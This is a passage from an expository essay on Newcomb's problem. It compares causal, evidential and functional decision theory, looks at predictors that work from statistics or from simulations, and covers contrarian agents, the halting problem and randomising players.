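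1. Suppose both players know that Mary will cheat. Peter would then refuse to deal, because 0 is better than −1, and Mary would never get the chance. Foreseeing this outcome prevents it, so it can't be the one they foresee.
2. Peter is left with refusing, for 0, or trusting Mary and getting 1. He trusts her.
3. Mary's only remaining move is to keep her side of the bargain.

Both players end up with 1. The exchange has the same structure as the hitchhiker's agreement with the driver in the desert, with Mary as the hitchhiker who has already reached the city.

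Fourny and colleagues prove that this method always leaves exactly one outcome in finite two-player games where the players can see all earlier moves, nothing is left to chance and nobody is indifferent between two outcomes. They also prove that no other outcome is better for both players. But when players choose without seeing each other's moves, some games have no equilibrium of this kind, according to *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime* (2019). *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018) notes that the players don't have to be perfect predictors to reach the same outcome, as long as they believe that they all are.

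A critic will ask what stops Mary from cheating once she sees that Peter has trusted her, since cheating would then get her a payoff of 2. Fourny and colleagues reply that she can't rationally make a move that Peter would have foreseen and prevented. A causal decision theorist would say that if she cheated, Peter would have been wrong about her.

Fourny and colleagues regard one-boxers and two-boxers as equally rational people who make opposite assumptions about whether the past depends on their choice. But if both assumptions are about the same predictor, they can't both be true. Fourny and colleagues also describe counterfactual dependence as statistical dependence, which is too weak for their argument. If a predictor goes by birthplace, the forecasts depend statistically on people's choices, yet the forecast about the woman from Leeds would have been wrong if she had one-boxed. *Extending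 quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory* (2026) gives the stronger condition the argument needs, which is that the players predict each other correctly in all possible worlds. If Peter had only a good record of judging people like Mary, she could cheat without contradicting anything he knew.

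## Whether it matters how the forecast is made

Two predictors can be equally accurate and work in different ways. Neal imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. Most of the Italians eat spaghetti, most are Catholic, and all have read *The Divine Comedy*. Most of the Norwegians don't eat spaghetti, most are Protestant, and all have read *Peer Gynt*. Some of these differences may affect how people approach Newcomb's problem, and others may only correlate with the ones that do. The town's predictor correctly predicts 80% of one-boxers and 80% of two-boxers. You don't know what information it uses. It might be church membership lists, library loans, restaurant orders or bowling scores.

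Suppose one predictor goes by bowling scores and is right 80% of the time about each choice. A second predictor scans your brain and simulates your reasoning almost perfectly, but a careless assistant fills one box in five wrongly, so it is also right 80% of the time about each choice.

If your credence that the forecast is right is 0.8 with either predictor, EDT treats them alike. One-boxing has an expected value of $800,000 and two-boxing $201,000. But in practice your credences might differ. Once you learn your bowling score and how the predictor uses it, your choice gives you no further evidence about what is in the box. It is much harder to learn something about yourself that undermines the simulator's record in this way, because if you get a headache or think of a clever argument for two-boxing, the simulated person probably did too. An EDT agent may therefore trust the simulator more,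 but only because she has better evidence that its record applies to her.

CDT recommends two-boxing against both predictors, at least if you are sure you aren't the person being simulated. FDT recommends two-boxing against the predictor that uses bowling scores and one-boxing against the simulator.

### How FDT tells the two apart

Yudkowsky and Soares treat a decision procedure as a mathematical function. Its input is what an agent believes and wants, and its output is an act. Their reasoning about the simulator can be set out like this:

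1. When you choose, your brain works out what your decision procedure recommends in this problem.
2. The simulator has an accurate model of you, so it has already worked out what the same procedure recommends in the same problem.
3. A function has only one output for each input, so the two results must match, like the answers of two working calculators given the same sum.
4. So if your procedure had a different output, both your act and the model's result would be different.
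5. The predictor fills the box according to the model's result.

Therefore, you should compare one-boxing with a box that is probably full to two-boxing with a box that is probably empty.

The careless assistant weakens this dependence without removing it. You can still infer a good deal about one calculator from another, even though a cosmic ray might have disturbed one of them. The two calculators don't need a common cause either. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that if humans and aliens had discovered arithmetic independently, their calculators would still agree. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) likewise write that an FDT agent assumes every implementation of a function gives the same result, even when she imagines a result it doesn't actually give.

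For the bowling scores, the argument fails at step 2. Being Norwegian may have influenced your decision procedure, perhaps through a book you read or a discussion of predestination at church, but the influence runs only in that direction. If the procedure you actually use gave a different answer, you would still be Norwegian, and your bowling scores and the forecast would be the same. The same goes for a gene that inclines people towards one choice.

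It would be different if you imagined having used another procedure, since a person who reasoned differently might well have had different ancestors. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant of FDT that asks about other procedures. They drop it because the agent would still have to imagine predictors responding as though her actual procedure had behaved differently, which is the difficulty the variant was meant to avoid.

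They also offer a test that doesn't assume FDT, taken from Yudkowsky's earlier work. The test is whether a CDT agent would bind herself to an action in advance if she could. She would gladly bind herself to one-boxing before the predictor makes its forecast, but she would decline to bind herself to not smoking in the smoking lesion case, because only the first would cause a better outcome. In Neal's town, she would pay to bind herself before the simulator scanned her, but not if the predictor went by bowling scores, since a promise to one-box won't change how well she bowls. A causal decision theorist can accept all this and still two-box once the predictor has filled the boxes.

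A predictor can have an accurate model without running a simulation. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the model to be a mental picture of the agent or notes on scratch paper. Even statistics could be enough, if they were the right ones. Suppose the town's predictor sorted people by decision theory and had watched many FDT agents choose. How often they one-boxed depends on what FDT recommends in this problem, so a forecast based on that frequency depends on it too. FDT agents need to know whether the forecast depends on their procedure's output, and the distinction between statistics and simulation is only a rough guide to that.

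### Where a correlation becomes a model

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill objects that no sharp line separates a mere statistical regularity from a prediction, so FDT's advice must change abruptly at some arbitrary point. In one example, a physical process such as a lesion inclines people to one-box and also puts money in the opaque box, with no agent involved. Here FDT recommends two-boxing. MacAskill then adds an agent who looks at the process and puts money in the boxes of the people it inclines to one-box. He supposes that FDT would now recommend one-boxing, and asks why it should matter so much that the influence passes through an agent.

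On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, how the forecast is made shouldn't matter. The predictor only reads the lesion, which would have been the same whatever the agent's decision procedure recommended, so an FDT agent should take both boxes in both cases.

MacAskill's other example, which is harder to answer, is a long series of cases in which the process becomes slightly more complicated each time, until it is a full predictor. FDT recommends two-boxing in the first case and one-boxing in the last, so a tiny physical change somewhere in the series must reverse FDT's recommendation. MacAskill finds it very implausible that so small a change could affect what you ought to do.

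Demski replied under MacAskill's essay that every theory based on expected value has such points. If one act is worth 0.999 and another 1, a slight change can reverse their order. CDT's advice can also change when an agent becomes slightly more confident that her act causes something.

A mixed predictor illustrates the reply. Suppose it simulates a fraction *m* of players and uses bowling scores for the rest, with 80% accuracy either way, and you don't know which method it used for you. For an FDT agent, the advantage of one-boxing is

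$600,000 × *m* − $1,000

This rises smoothly from −$1,000 when *m* is 0 to $599,000 when *m* is 1. The advice changes when *m* is 1/600, but near that point the two acts are worth almost the same.

The reply works less well for a single predictor that has a crude sketch of your reasoning. To use a formula like this one, an FDT agent needs a number for how far the forecast depends on her procedure. She can't get that number from the predictor's accuracy, because a forecast based on a crude sketch and one based on a bowling score could be right equally often while depending on her procedure to different degrees. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an imperfect model weakens the dependence, but they don't explain how to measure it. So MacAskill's series shows a gap in the theory, even if a sudden change of advice is no problem in itself.

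### Which function is a brain computing?

MacAskill's second objection is that no fact settles which function a physical process computes. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign wherever ours would not, and omits it wherever ours would show one. If the foreign sign means what ours does, the second calculator computes the negative of each answer. If it means the opposite, the two compute the same thing and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks neither description is right as a matter of deeper fact. In the same way, he argues, whether a predictor ran your decision procedure depends on how you choose to interpret what went on inside it.

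A defender of FDT can reply that the example is harmless. On either interpretation, if the sum had a different answer, both displays would be different. An FDT agent only needs the forecast to vary in a regular way with her procedure's output, and a reversed sign doesn't prevent that.

But MacAskill's worry applies beyond this example, because someone who is free enough in matching physical states to steps of a calculation can interpret almost any complicated process as computing almost anything. If part of the American economy happened to match your decision procedure under some interpretation, FDT would seem to require you to imagine the economy changing with your choice. Ruling this out requires some restriction on which interpretations count. Yudkowsky and Soares say that they talk about functions only to simplify the exposition, and they stay neutral about what computations are. That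 is hard to do, because the act FDT recommends depends on what counts as a computation.

They do have a reply to the related complaint that an FDT agent must reason about impossibilities, since a fixed function couldn't have had a different output. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture (that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) were false, although they may be supposing a contradiction. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) adds that any deterministic procedure for comparing options has to consider outputs that it won't, and so can't, give. This makes FDT's problem look less peculiar but doesn't solve it.

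Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal and recommended major revisions, argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that FDT is wrong. One of his cases has no predictor. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children. Schwarz points out that FDT agents in this situation have much worse lives than CDT agents.

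The father makes no forecast, but he ran the same procedure on the same problem as his son, and FDT's kind of dependence requires nothing more. Defenders can call the comparison unfair to FDT, because the father follows FDT whatever theory his son uses. If every father used the same theory as his son, most CDT agents in this situation would never have been born. That answers the complaint about who has the better life, but not the objection that a man who already exists shouldn't choose misery in order to have been born. The same intuition supports taking the $1,000 when you can see the million.

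### The case for two-boxing against statistics

CDT and FDT agree about the bowling scores, so Neal's argument for two-boxing in the town is directed at people who accept EDT. It builds on what he says about the population game in Toronto and runs roughly as follows:

1. Some set of causal connections links your choice to the forecast, perhaps through religion, education, family or skill at bowling.
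2. If you knew exactly what those connections were and how the predictor used them, you should clearly take both boxes.
3. This is true of every set of connections that you think possible.
4. If one act is better in every possible case, it is still better when you don't know which case is actual. Economists and psychologists call this the sure-thing principle.

Therefore, you should take both boxes.

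Neal thinks this reasoning is easier to follow in the smoking lesion case, where you only have to imagine two possibilities (having the lesion or not), than in a realistic Newcomb problem, where there are an enormous number.

Step 2 depends on what full knowledge includes. If it includes what the predictor found out about you, such as your bowling score, then EDT also favours two-boxing. If you know everything about how the town works except your own score, EDT favours one-boxing. If step 2 includes the score, EDT's defenders will reject step 4 instead, because your choice affects how probable you should think each case is. The argument is persuasive if you already think that such probabilities shouldn't guide action.

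The philosopher John Pollock, whom Neal quotes, made a similar argument with a gene test. Suppose you learn that the predictor bases its forecast on a gene with two variants, one found in people who tend to one-box and the other in people who tend to two-box. You can take a test to find out which variant you have, which is free in one version of the case and costs $500 in another. Pollock thinks everyone would agree that you should take both boxes once you know the result, whichever it is. He concludes that you should take both without the test, and that paying $500 for it would be a waste.

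Ahmed replies that you face different problems before and after the test, because your choice is evidence of what is in the box only before the test. One-boxing can therefore be rational before the test and two-boxing after it. Anyone who assumes that this change doesn't matter, because you have learned nothing new about what your act would cause, is assuming that EDT is false.

A numerical example shows what Ahmed has to accept. Suppose half the population has each gene variant, the forecast is right 80% of the time for each choice, and you are undecided. By chance, you are offered the test after the predictor has filled the boxes. (Neal notes that such offers must be rare, or they would spoil the data behind the forecasts.) Accepting the offer is no evidence about your gene.

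| | Box full | Box empty | EDT's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box without the test | $1,000,000 | $0 | $800,000 |
| Two-box without the test | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $201,000 |
| Pay $500 for the test, then two-box | $1,000,500 | $500 | $500,500 |

An undecided EDT agent should refuse the test, even if it is free, and take one box. After the test, one-boxing would no longer give her evidence that her box is full. If she were already almost certain that she would one-box, she should pay for the test, because she would then think her box about 80% likely to be full, and the test would leave her free to take the extra $1,000.

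In the last two rows, she oddly values paying for the test and then two-boxing at nearly $300,000 more than two-boxing without it, although paying leaves her $500 poorer whatever the box contains. Ahmed can explain this ranking, since two-boxing is bad news about her gene only if she hasn't taken the test. Many people will still see the ranking as a reason to reject EDT.

Neal accepts Pollock's conclusion but not all of his reasoning. Pollock at first supposes that the gene affects only people's intuitions, so that rational people two-box whichever variant they have, and calculates that they will average $501,000. But if that is right, a rational person's two-boxing is no evidence that her box is empty, so she isn't facing a Newcomb problem. Pollock later considers a more complex property that predicts even careful deliberators' choices, and suggests that it may force some of them to take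 one box. Neal replies that if such a property made choices involuntary, it would do so whether or not a predictor used it.

### You may be the simulation

Neal would take one box against some predictors. He argues that accuracy as high as 99.99% would require a detailed simulation of each player's thoughts. Some people's choices might depend on whether an old memory surfaces or a pencil breaks mid-calculation, and no set of categories could capture that. The predictor would also have to simulate the room, without any clue that it wasn't real. On Neal's view of the mind, the simulated player would be conscious and have much the same thoughts as the real one, so when you choose, you don't know which of them you are.

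The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had suggested this in 2005, and Neal in 2006. Neal finds it strange that other writers describe the simulation without noticing the consequence. Lewis, for instance, didn't ask how he would know he wasn't his own replica.

If you are the simulated player, your choice causes the predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty. The table shows what the real player receives.

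| | You are real; the simulated player one-boxed | You are real; the simulated player two-boxed | You are simulated; the real player one-boxes | You are simulated; the real player two-boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You one-box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You two-box | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Gain from one-boxing | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

Neither act is better in every column, so the dominance argument no longer applies. Neal gives each identity a probability of one half. Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing is then

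0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

The predictor's accuracy doesn't appear in this sum. Under EDT, the advantage is $999,000 × R, about twice as large when R is close to 1. An EDT agent also counts her choice as evidence that the other player will choose the same way, while a CDT agent counts only what her choice causes. Both theories favour one-boxing, so Neal concludes that near-perfect prediction can't help decide between them. He also thinks this weakens the case for EDT, because many people find one-boxing most attractive when the predictor is nearly perfect.

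The argument depends on functionalism, the view that having a mind comes from how a system's states are organised and interact, whatever the system is made of. If functionalism is false, the simulation might behave exactly like you without being conscious. You would then know that you were the real player, and Neal thinks you should two-box, as you would against a predictor that used categories.

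You don't have to be sure of functionalism for the argument to work. If *s* is your probability of being the simulated player, CDT favours one-boxing when

*s* × $1,000,000 > (1 − *s*) × $1,000

which is true when *s* is above 1/1,001. Suppose you would give each identity a probability of one half if simulated people are conscious. A credence of about 0.2% that they are is then enough. Neal assumes that you know the predictor uses simulations, but the sum also covers someone who merely suspects it, and in many stories about Omega that suspicion would be reasonable. A two-boxer can answer that Newcomb's problem stipulates that you choose after the predictor has filled the boxes, which rules out your being the simulation. Neal grants that someone could read the problem this way, but he would then say that a Newcomb problem with nearly perfect prediction is impossible.

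A better reason to doubt that accurate prediction must create a conscious copy is that the predictor needs to get only one choice right. A model of how you reason about the boxes might predict that choice without including your childhood memories or the feel of the chair, and it might be no more conscious than a chess program. Neal's examples of the memory and the pencil show that some people would be hard to model this way, but how many is an empirical question. An unconscious model would not be enough for Neal's argument, but it would be enough for FDT's, which needs only a calculation that depends on the same procedure as your choice. If the predictors were all 99% accurate, the advice would be as follows.

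| How the predictor works | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses bowling scores, and you don't know yours | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |
| Has an accurate but unconscious model of your reasoning | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Runs a conscious simulation you can't tell yourself apart from | One box, if you care about the real player's payoff | One box | One box |

It is also unclear whether anyone could build the third predictor. Under classical physics, a predictor could in principle measure you to any degree of precision. Quantum physics rules out making a perfect copy of a physical state without disturbing it, so the predictor would have to rely on thinking depending only on coarser features of the brain. Neal suspects that a simulation could be good enough to be conscious and yet sometimes choose differently from the person it copied. An AI running on an ordinary digital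 computer would be much easier to duplicate exactly, but Neal regards that as a separate problem, partly because it isn't clear whether two identical runs of a program would be two conscious beings or one.

The argument's second premise is that the simulated player cares what the real one gets. Her existence will presumably end soon after she chooses, whatever she does. If she cares only about herself, her choice affects nothing she values if she is simulated, so she should choose as though she were real. EDT then recommends taking one box and CDT recommends taking both, as in the standard problem.

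Neal thinks such indifference would be bizarre in someone whose thoughts are almost identical to the real player's and who can't be sure she isn't that player. He also doubts that it is coherent. He says that who you are changes from minute to minute, so a person who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her future self.

This last step needs more argument. Your future self will develop from you, keeping your memories and carrying out your plans, but the real player won't develop from the simulated one. An egoist could treat that as the difference that matters. Decision theorists also usually take people's aims as given. CDT therefore supports one-boxing only for people with certain aims, and this result doesn't extend to every case involving copies. If two duplicates are in a Prisoner's Dilemma and each cares only about her own money, both should defect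 according to CDT, even if neither knows which duplicate she is.

Still, the premise requires very little concern for the real player. Suppose that, if you are the simulated player, you value each dollar the real player receives as much as *k* dollars of your own. If you are equally likely to be either player, CDT favours one-boxing whenever *k* is above 0.001, or a tenth of a cent per dollar.

### Several unreliable simulations

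A predictor whose simulations are imperfect might run several and go with the majority. Neal works out what happens with three simulations if every player, real or simulated, one-boxes with the same probability *p*, with separate random results. The probability that at least two of the three simulated players one-box is

*q* = 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³

On average, the real player receives

$1,000,000 × *q* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*)

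This is highest when *p* is about 0.99983, which means two-boxing roughly once in 6,000 times. The average is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than from always one-boxing. A single simulated player who two-boxes is outvoted, so two-boxing this rarely almost never empties the opaque box, and the real player sometimes gets the extra $1,000. If the transparent box held $100,000 instead, the best policy would be to two-box about once in 59 times, for an average gain of roughly $843.

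The players themselves would reach the same answer. Each has a one-in-four chance of being real and a three-in-four chance of being simulated. A simulated player's choice matters only if the other two simulated players disagree, which has probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore

−0.25 × $1,000 + 0.75 × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

If everyone else were certain to one-box, you could safely take both boxes, because no single vote would change the forecast. If the others were much less likely to one-box, your vote would have a large enough chance of changing the forecast that you would do better to take one box. You would be indifferent between the two choices at the same value of *p* as before. CDT and EDT agree here, because Neal assumes that your chosen probability is evidence about what the others will do but that the result of your randomising is not.

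Neal takes this to refute the idea that you and your simulations are one person who must always make the same choice. The refutation depends on you and your simulations getting separate random results. If you decided by adding up the digits of your phone number, every accurate simulation would get the same total and make the same choice. An FDT agent could also accept Neal's calculation, because she and her simulations share a decision procedure, and its output can be an instruction to two-box one time in 6,000.

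## Whether a predictor must be able to forecast every agent

There may be people a predictor can't forecast, however it works. Some readers think this makes Newcomb's problem incoherent. They accept that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once accuracy exceeds 0.5005, but they think the predictor must be that accurate for every possible way of choosing, since otherwise you could choose in a way that defeats it. Because theorems in computer science rule out a program that correctly forecasts every other program, they conclude that the predictor is impossible.

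Philosophers have doubted the predictor on other grounds. Neal quotes J. L. Mackie's 1977 claim that no conceivable situation fits everything the problem seems to specify. Schlesinger (1977), in *The Unpredictability of Some Human Choices*, denies that the "so called predictor" has great powers of prediction. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, Aaronson calls people who dismiss the set-up as contradictory "the Wittgensteins" and admits he used to be one.

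### Doing the opposite of the forecast

The argument about defeating a predictor is older than the published literature on Newcomb's problem. Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, described an agent who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about anything else at stake. He called such an agent a "contrapredictive", though "contrarian" is simpler. The argument goes like this:

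1. Suppose the predictor infers from its information that the contrarian will perform a certain act.
2. The contrarian knows what information the predictor has, and has time to repeat the inference before choosing.
3. The contrarian therefore learns the forecast.
4. He is free to perform a different act, and he wants to falsify the forecast, so he does.

Therefore, the predictor can't correctly infer his choice from that information.

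Logicians call this a diagonal argument, after Georg Cantor's method of constructing a sequence that differs from every sequence on a list. Reversing its first answer doesn't help the predictor, because the contrarian repeats the whole calculation, including any reversals, and does the opposite of the final answer. A lucky guess could still be right, but Scriven was concerned with forecasts that the predictor has reason to trust.

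If the forecast is two-boxing, you can falsify it only by leaving the $1,000 and going home with nothing. To be a contrarian by Scriven's definition, you would have to value falsifying the forecast at more than $1,000. The players in the standard problem care only about money, so they aren't contrarians. If they learned the forecast, they would gain by defying it only when it was one-boxing.

### Can both sides finish calculating?

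A year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson pointed out that Scriven's argument tacitly assumes the predictor and the contrarian can both do all the calculating they need to. The predictor has to work out what the contrarian will do, including the contrarian's own calculation, and the contrarian has to repeat the predictor's calculation. How much calculating each must do therefore depends on how much the other does.

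Lewis and Richardson see no reason to believe that the predictor and the contrarian can both finish their calculations. If only the predictor finishes, the contrarian never learns the forecast and the predictor is right. If only the contrarian finishes, the predictor has to guess, and its failure shows only that it needed more computing power.

Giving the contrarian unlimited time doesn't help. If he can have it, so can the predictor, and each can then keep calculating until the other has finished. Either both eventually finish, which is the premise in dispute, or neither ever stops. Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

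Their reply turns on the difference between two claims:

- For every predictor, there is a possible agent who defeats it.
- There is a possible agent who defeats every predictor.

Lewis and Richardson accept the first claim and reject the second, which they think Scriven wanted. Scriven's comparison with Gödel's theorem fits the first claim better. Gödel showed that certain formal systems still leave something unprovable however much you strengthen them, and Scriven likewise expected each increase in knowledge to make some predictions possible and others impossible. He also conceded that a contrarian with n options can be sure of falsifying only n − 1 predictors. With two options, he can be sure of falsifying only one, because if a second predictor makes the opposite forecast, he has to prove one of them right.

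### What the halting problem adds

Alan Turing used a diagonal argument to show that no machine can solve the halting problem, which means determining for every program whether it will eventually stop. Dorst's *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability* presents the proof as a story about a contrarian. If a machine could solve the halting problem, someone could write a program that uses the machine to predict whether the program itself will stop. The program would run forever if the prediction was that it would stop, and stop if the prediction was that it would run forever, so either prediction would be wrong.

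Rice's theorem extends this result from whether a program stops to every fact about what a program computes, except facts that are true of all programs or of none. Some programs output "one box" and others don't, so no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will output "one box".

Tossing coins wouldn't help the predictor. Suppose it makes a fixed number of tosses and forecasts one-boxing with some probability. A program that can calculate this probability can choose whichever act the predictor is less likely to forecast, so the predictor is right at most half the time. So the objectors are correct that no predictor could be 50.05% accurate against every program.

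But Turing's and Rice's theorems concern programs that may run for any length of time, and people have to choose before they get tired or die. Suppose every program must choose within a million steps. A predictor can then forecast every program correctly by running it for a million steps. To defy this predictor, a program would have to finish repeating the predictor's work within a million steps, but that work includes running the program itself for up to a million steps. The deadline therefore prevents the predictor and the program from both finishing, as Lewis and Richardson suspected.

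The theorems also don't show that any particular program is impossible to forecast. Any given program either outputs "one box" or doesn't, so either a predictor that always says "yes" or one that always says "no" will be right about it. The theorems don't limit how often a predictor can be right about the people who actually play, either.

Aaronson compares forecasting people with the halting problem to show how powerful a predictor must be. He argues that because you could base your choice on any childhood memory or passing feeling, anyone who can reliably forecast that choice can forecast everything else about you. A commenter replied that people have limited computing power, so they can't base a choice on just anything.

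### When someone reveals the forecast

A contrarian doesn't have to calculate anything if somebody tells him the forecast. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, use this version. Let the agent's act A be 0 or 1, and let P be the number that the predictor must write down beforehand. A correct forecast requires P = A. A contrarian who has seen P ensures that A = not-P. Together these require

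P = not-P

which has no solution. The predictor could have unlimited knowledge and computing power and still fail.

Rummens and Cuypers present this as an answer to Lewis and Richardson, whom they criticise for making the paradox depend on speed. Both pairs can be right, because Lewis and Richardson were discussing a different version, in which the agent has to work out the forecast for himself and computing power matters.

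Rummens and Cuypers also show that a predictor can know what will happen and still be unable to make a correct forecast. If the predictor writes 0 whenever it finds no solution, everyone, including the predictor, can work out that the contrarian will choose 1. An observer outside the universe could forecast this correctly, but the predictor can't write down the right answer because doing so would change what the contrarian does.

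Defying a forecast requires neither free will nor a rebellious temperament. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, imagines a box with two lights that flashes red when someone enters the forecast "green", and green when someone enters "red". Even if you had built the device yourself, or written a short program that does the same, your forecast would be wrong if you had to enter it. You would have no difficulty if you kept your forecast to yourself and someone else entered theirs.

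Dorst lists three conditions that can't all hold: a perfect predictor makes a forecast about such a device, the device receives that forecast, and the device works properly. Newcomb's problem avoids the contradiction by dropping the second condition. The predictor uses its forecast to decide whether to fill the opaque box, but the box stays closed until you have chosen.

### Counting consistent forecasts

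Suppose the boxes are transparent and the predictor supplies the million if and only if it forecasts that you will one-box. You can then see what the forecast was. You could respond to what you see in four ways, and for each one you can count the forecasts that would come true.

| On seeing a full box | On seeing an empty box | Forecasts that would come true | What you get |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | One box | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
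| Both boxes | Both boxes | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| One box | Both boxes | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Both boxes | One box | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0, with the forecast wrong |

The last row describes the contrarian, for whom Rummens and Cuypers's equation has no solution. In the third row, you always do what the forecast says, so the equation becomes P = P and either forecast solves it. The predictor is certain to be right, but its accuracy doesn't determine whether you get a million or a thousand. To know which you get, you would need to know how the predictor chooses between the two forecasts.

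Ismael describes the same two possibilities with questions to an oracle. The oracle can't answer correctly if it is asked whether the answer it is about to display is "no", but either answer would be correct if it is asked whether that answer is "yes".

Rummens and Cuypers regard solvable cases as exceptional when the act depends on the forecast. Counting response patterns doesn't support this. Only one of the table's four rows has no solution, and with many options, about 63% of the possible patterns allow at least one correct forecast. These counts weight every pattern equally, and there is no reason to think people's responses are distributed that way.

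The rule that Yudkowsky and Soares use for the transparent boxes avoids the difficulty because their predictor forecasts only what an agent would do on seeing a full box, which is a single choice for each agent. The contrarian would take both boxes if he saw a full box, so the predictor doesn't supply the million. He then sees an empty box, takes only that one, and gets nothing. The forecast was still correct, because it was only about what he would do if the box were full.

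### A player who can work out the forecast

A player who can calculate what the predictor did can work out what is in a closed box as if it were transparent. In the problem known as "agent simulates predictor", the player has more computing power than the predictor, knows its program and has time to run it. The predictor can't run her program to the end, but it can reason about it. You can often tell what a long program will output without running it, for instance if its last line outputs "one box" whatever came before.

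Suppose the player follows EDT:

1. She runs the predictor's program and learns what it forecast.
2. Her choice is then no longer evidence about the opaque box, so she takes both boxes whatever the forecast was.
3. The predictor can work this out from her decision theory, without first knowing its own forecast.
4. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

Therefore, she gets $1,000.

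An EDT agent with less computing power couldn't complete the first step. She would one-box, and a predictor that understood her would give her the million. The stronger player's extra ability costs her $999,000 because she can't help using it. A CDT agent gets $1,000 with or without that ability. A player who would one-box whatever her calculation showed gets the million. An FDT agent would presumably do this if she treated a calculated forecast the way she treats a visible million.

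The forecast is correct in each of these cases, so an agent who knows how to work out a forecast doesn't defeat it unless she also does the opposite. If the player were a contrarian, the predictor could conclude from its general reasoning only that she would defy whatever it forecast.

### Accuracy with the person who plays

The best reason not to require accuracy about every agent is that the only forecast that affects your payoff is the one about you. A blood test can be good evidence about your health even if it fails on people with a rare antibody that you don't have. Similarly, EDT's calculation uses the probability that the predictor is right about you given each choice, so the predictor can be wrong about some other programs.

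Neal accepts a Newcomb problem as valid even if a small group of unusual participants don't meet its conditions. But he says the organisers may not exclude everyone who would make one of the two choices, or everyone inclined to think carefully. The problem would be uninteresting if the predictor were accurate only with thoughtless people, but it would still be interesting if the predictor failed only with people who had stolen its program.

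Objectors could answer that you might be one of the people the predictor gets wrong. How much this matters depends on what you can find out about its forecast. If you know the forecast or can calculate it, you can defy it, but then you are no longer in the standard problem.

If you want to defy the forecast but can't find out what it is, you don't know which act would defy it. You might one-box to surprise the predictor, reasoning that it expects someone like you to two-box, but a predictor that understood you well could have foreseen that too.

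You may not know whether you belong to the group that the predictor gets wrong. Suppose it is always wrong about a fraction *c* of players and right about 90% of the rest, with the same figures for one-boxers and two-boxers. If you have no idea which group you are in, your credence that the forecast is right should be 0.9 × (1 − *c*). Under EDT, you should one-box as long as this is above 0.5005, which means *c* must be below about 0.444. You should therefore still one-box if the predictor is always wrong about 40% of players.

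The objection does show that nobody could perfectly predict every agent in every circumstance, since some agents could see the forecast and defy it. Stories about an infallible Omega therefore have to limit whom it forecasts or what those people can know. The objection also affects how much a track record proves. Scriven imagined a mysterious device that forecasts a contrarian correctly during a trial period. Once the device has proved itself and the contrarian can use its readings, it must fail. A hundred successes with players who didn't know the forecast are therefore no evidence that the predictor would succeed with one who did.

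### Players who randomise

A contrarian who can't calculate the forecast can choose by tossing a coin. Scriven recommends a quantum device, whose output is unpredictable even in principle on the usual view of quantum theory. With two options, the predictor then has a 50% chance of being right. Lewis and Richardson point out that the agent is then only as unpredictable as the coin, and that this doesn't show anything special about people.

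Whether tossing a coin helps you in Newcomb's problem depends on how the predictor treats people who randomise. In Nozick's 1969 essay, the Being leaves the opaque box empty if it predicts that you will consciously randomise. It needs to foresee only that you will toss a coin, not how the coin will land. If it recognises every randomiser, tossing a coin gets you at most $1,000.

Aaronson uses a gentler rule. If you will one-box with probability *p*, the predictor forecasts one-boxing with the same probability, independently of how your coin lands. Your average payoff is then

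1,000,000*p*² + 1,001,000*p*(1 − *p*) + 1,000(1 − *p*)² = 1,000,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*)

The three terms on the left cover correctly predicted one-boxing, two-boxing when the million is in the box, and correctly predicted two-boxing. The fourth possibility, one-boxing with an empty box, pays nothing. The total is highest when *p* is 1, so you should one-box with certainty. If you toss a fair coin, this predictor is right about your act only half the time, although it knows your policy perfectly. Aaronson concludes that quantum randomness wouldn't remove the paradox, because the predictor needs to know only your probabilities.

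Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, generalise this to a predictor that makes mistakes. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of choice for agents who can't assign a probability to every hypothesis and who therefore judge a policy by its worst case among the hypotheses they allow. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor reads the player's policy and forecasts one-boxing with probability

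*p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*)

where *a* is its accuracy. When *a* is 1, the forecast probability is *p*, as in Aaronson's rule. When *a* is 0.5, it is one half whatever the policy.

Aryal and colleagues put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one, and find that one-boxing is best when *a* is above 0.55. With the standard amounts, the average payoff of a policy is

1,000,000 × [*p*(2*a* − 1) + (1 − *a*)] + 1,000 × (1 − *p*)

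Collecting the terms that contain *p* gives

1,000,000 × (1 − *a*) + 1,000 + *p* × [1,000,000 × (2*a* − 1) − 1,000]

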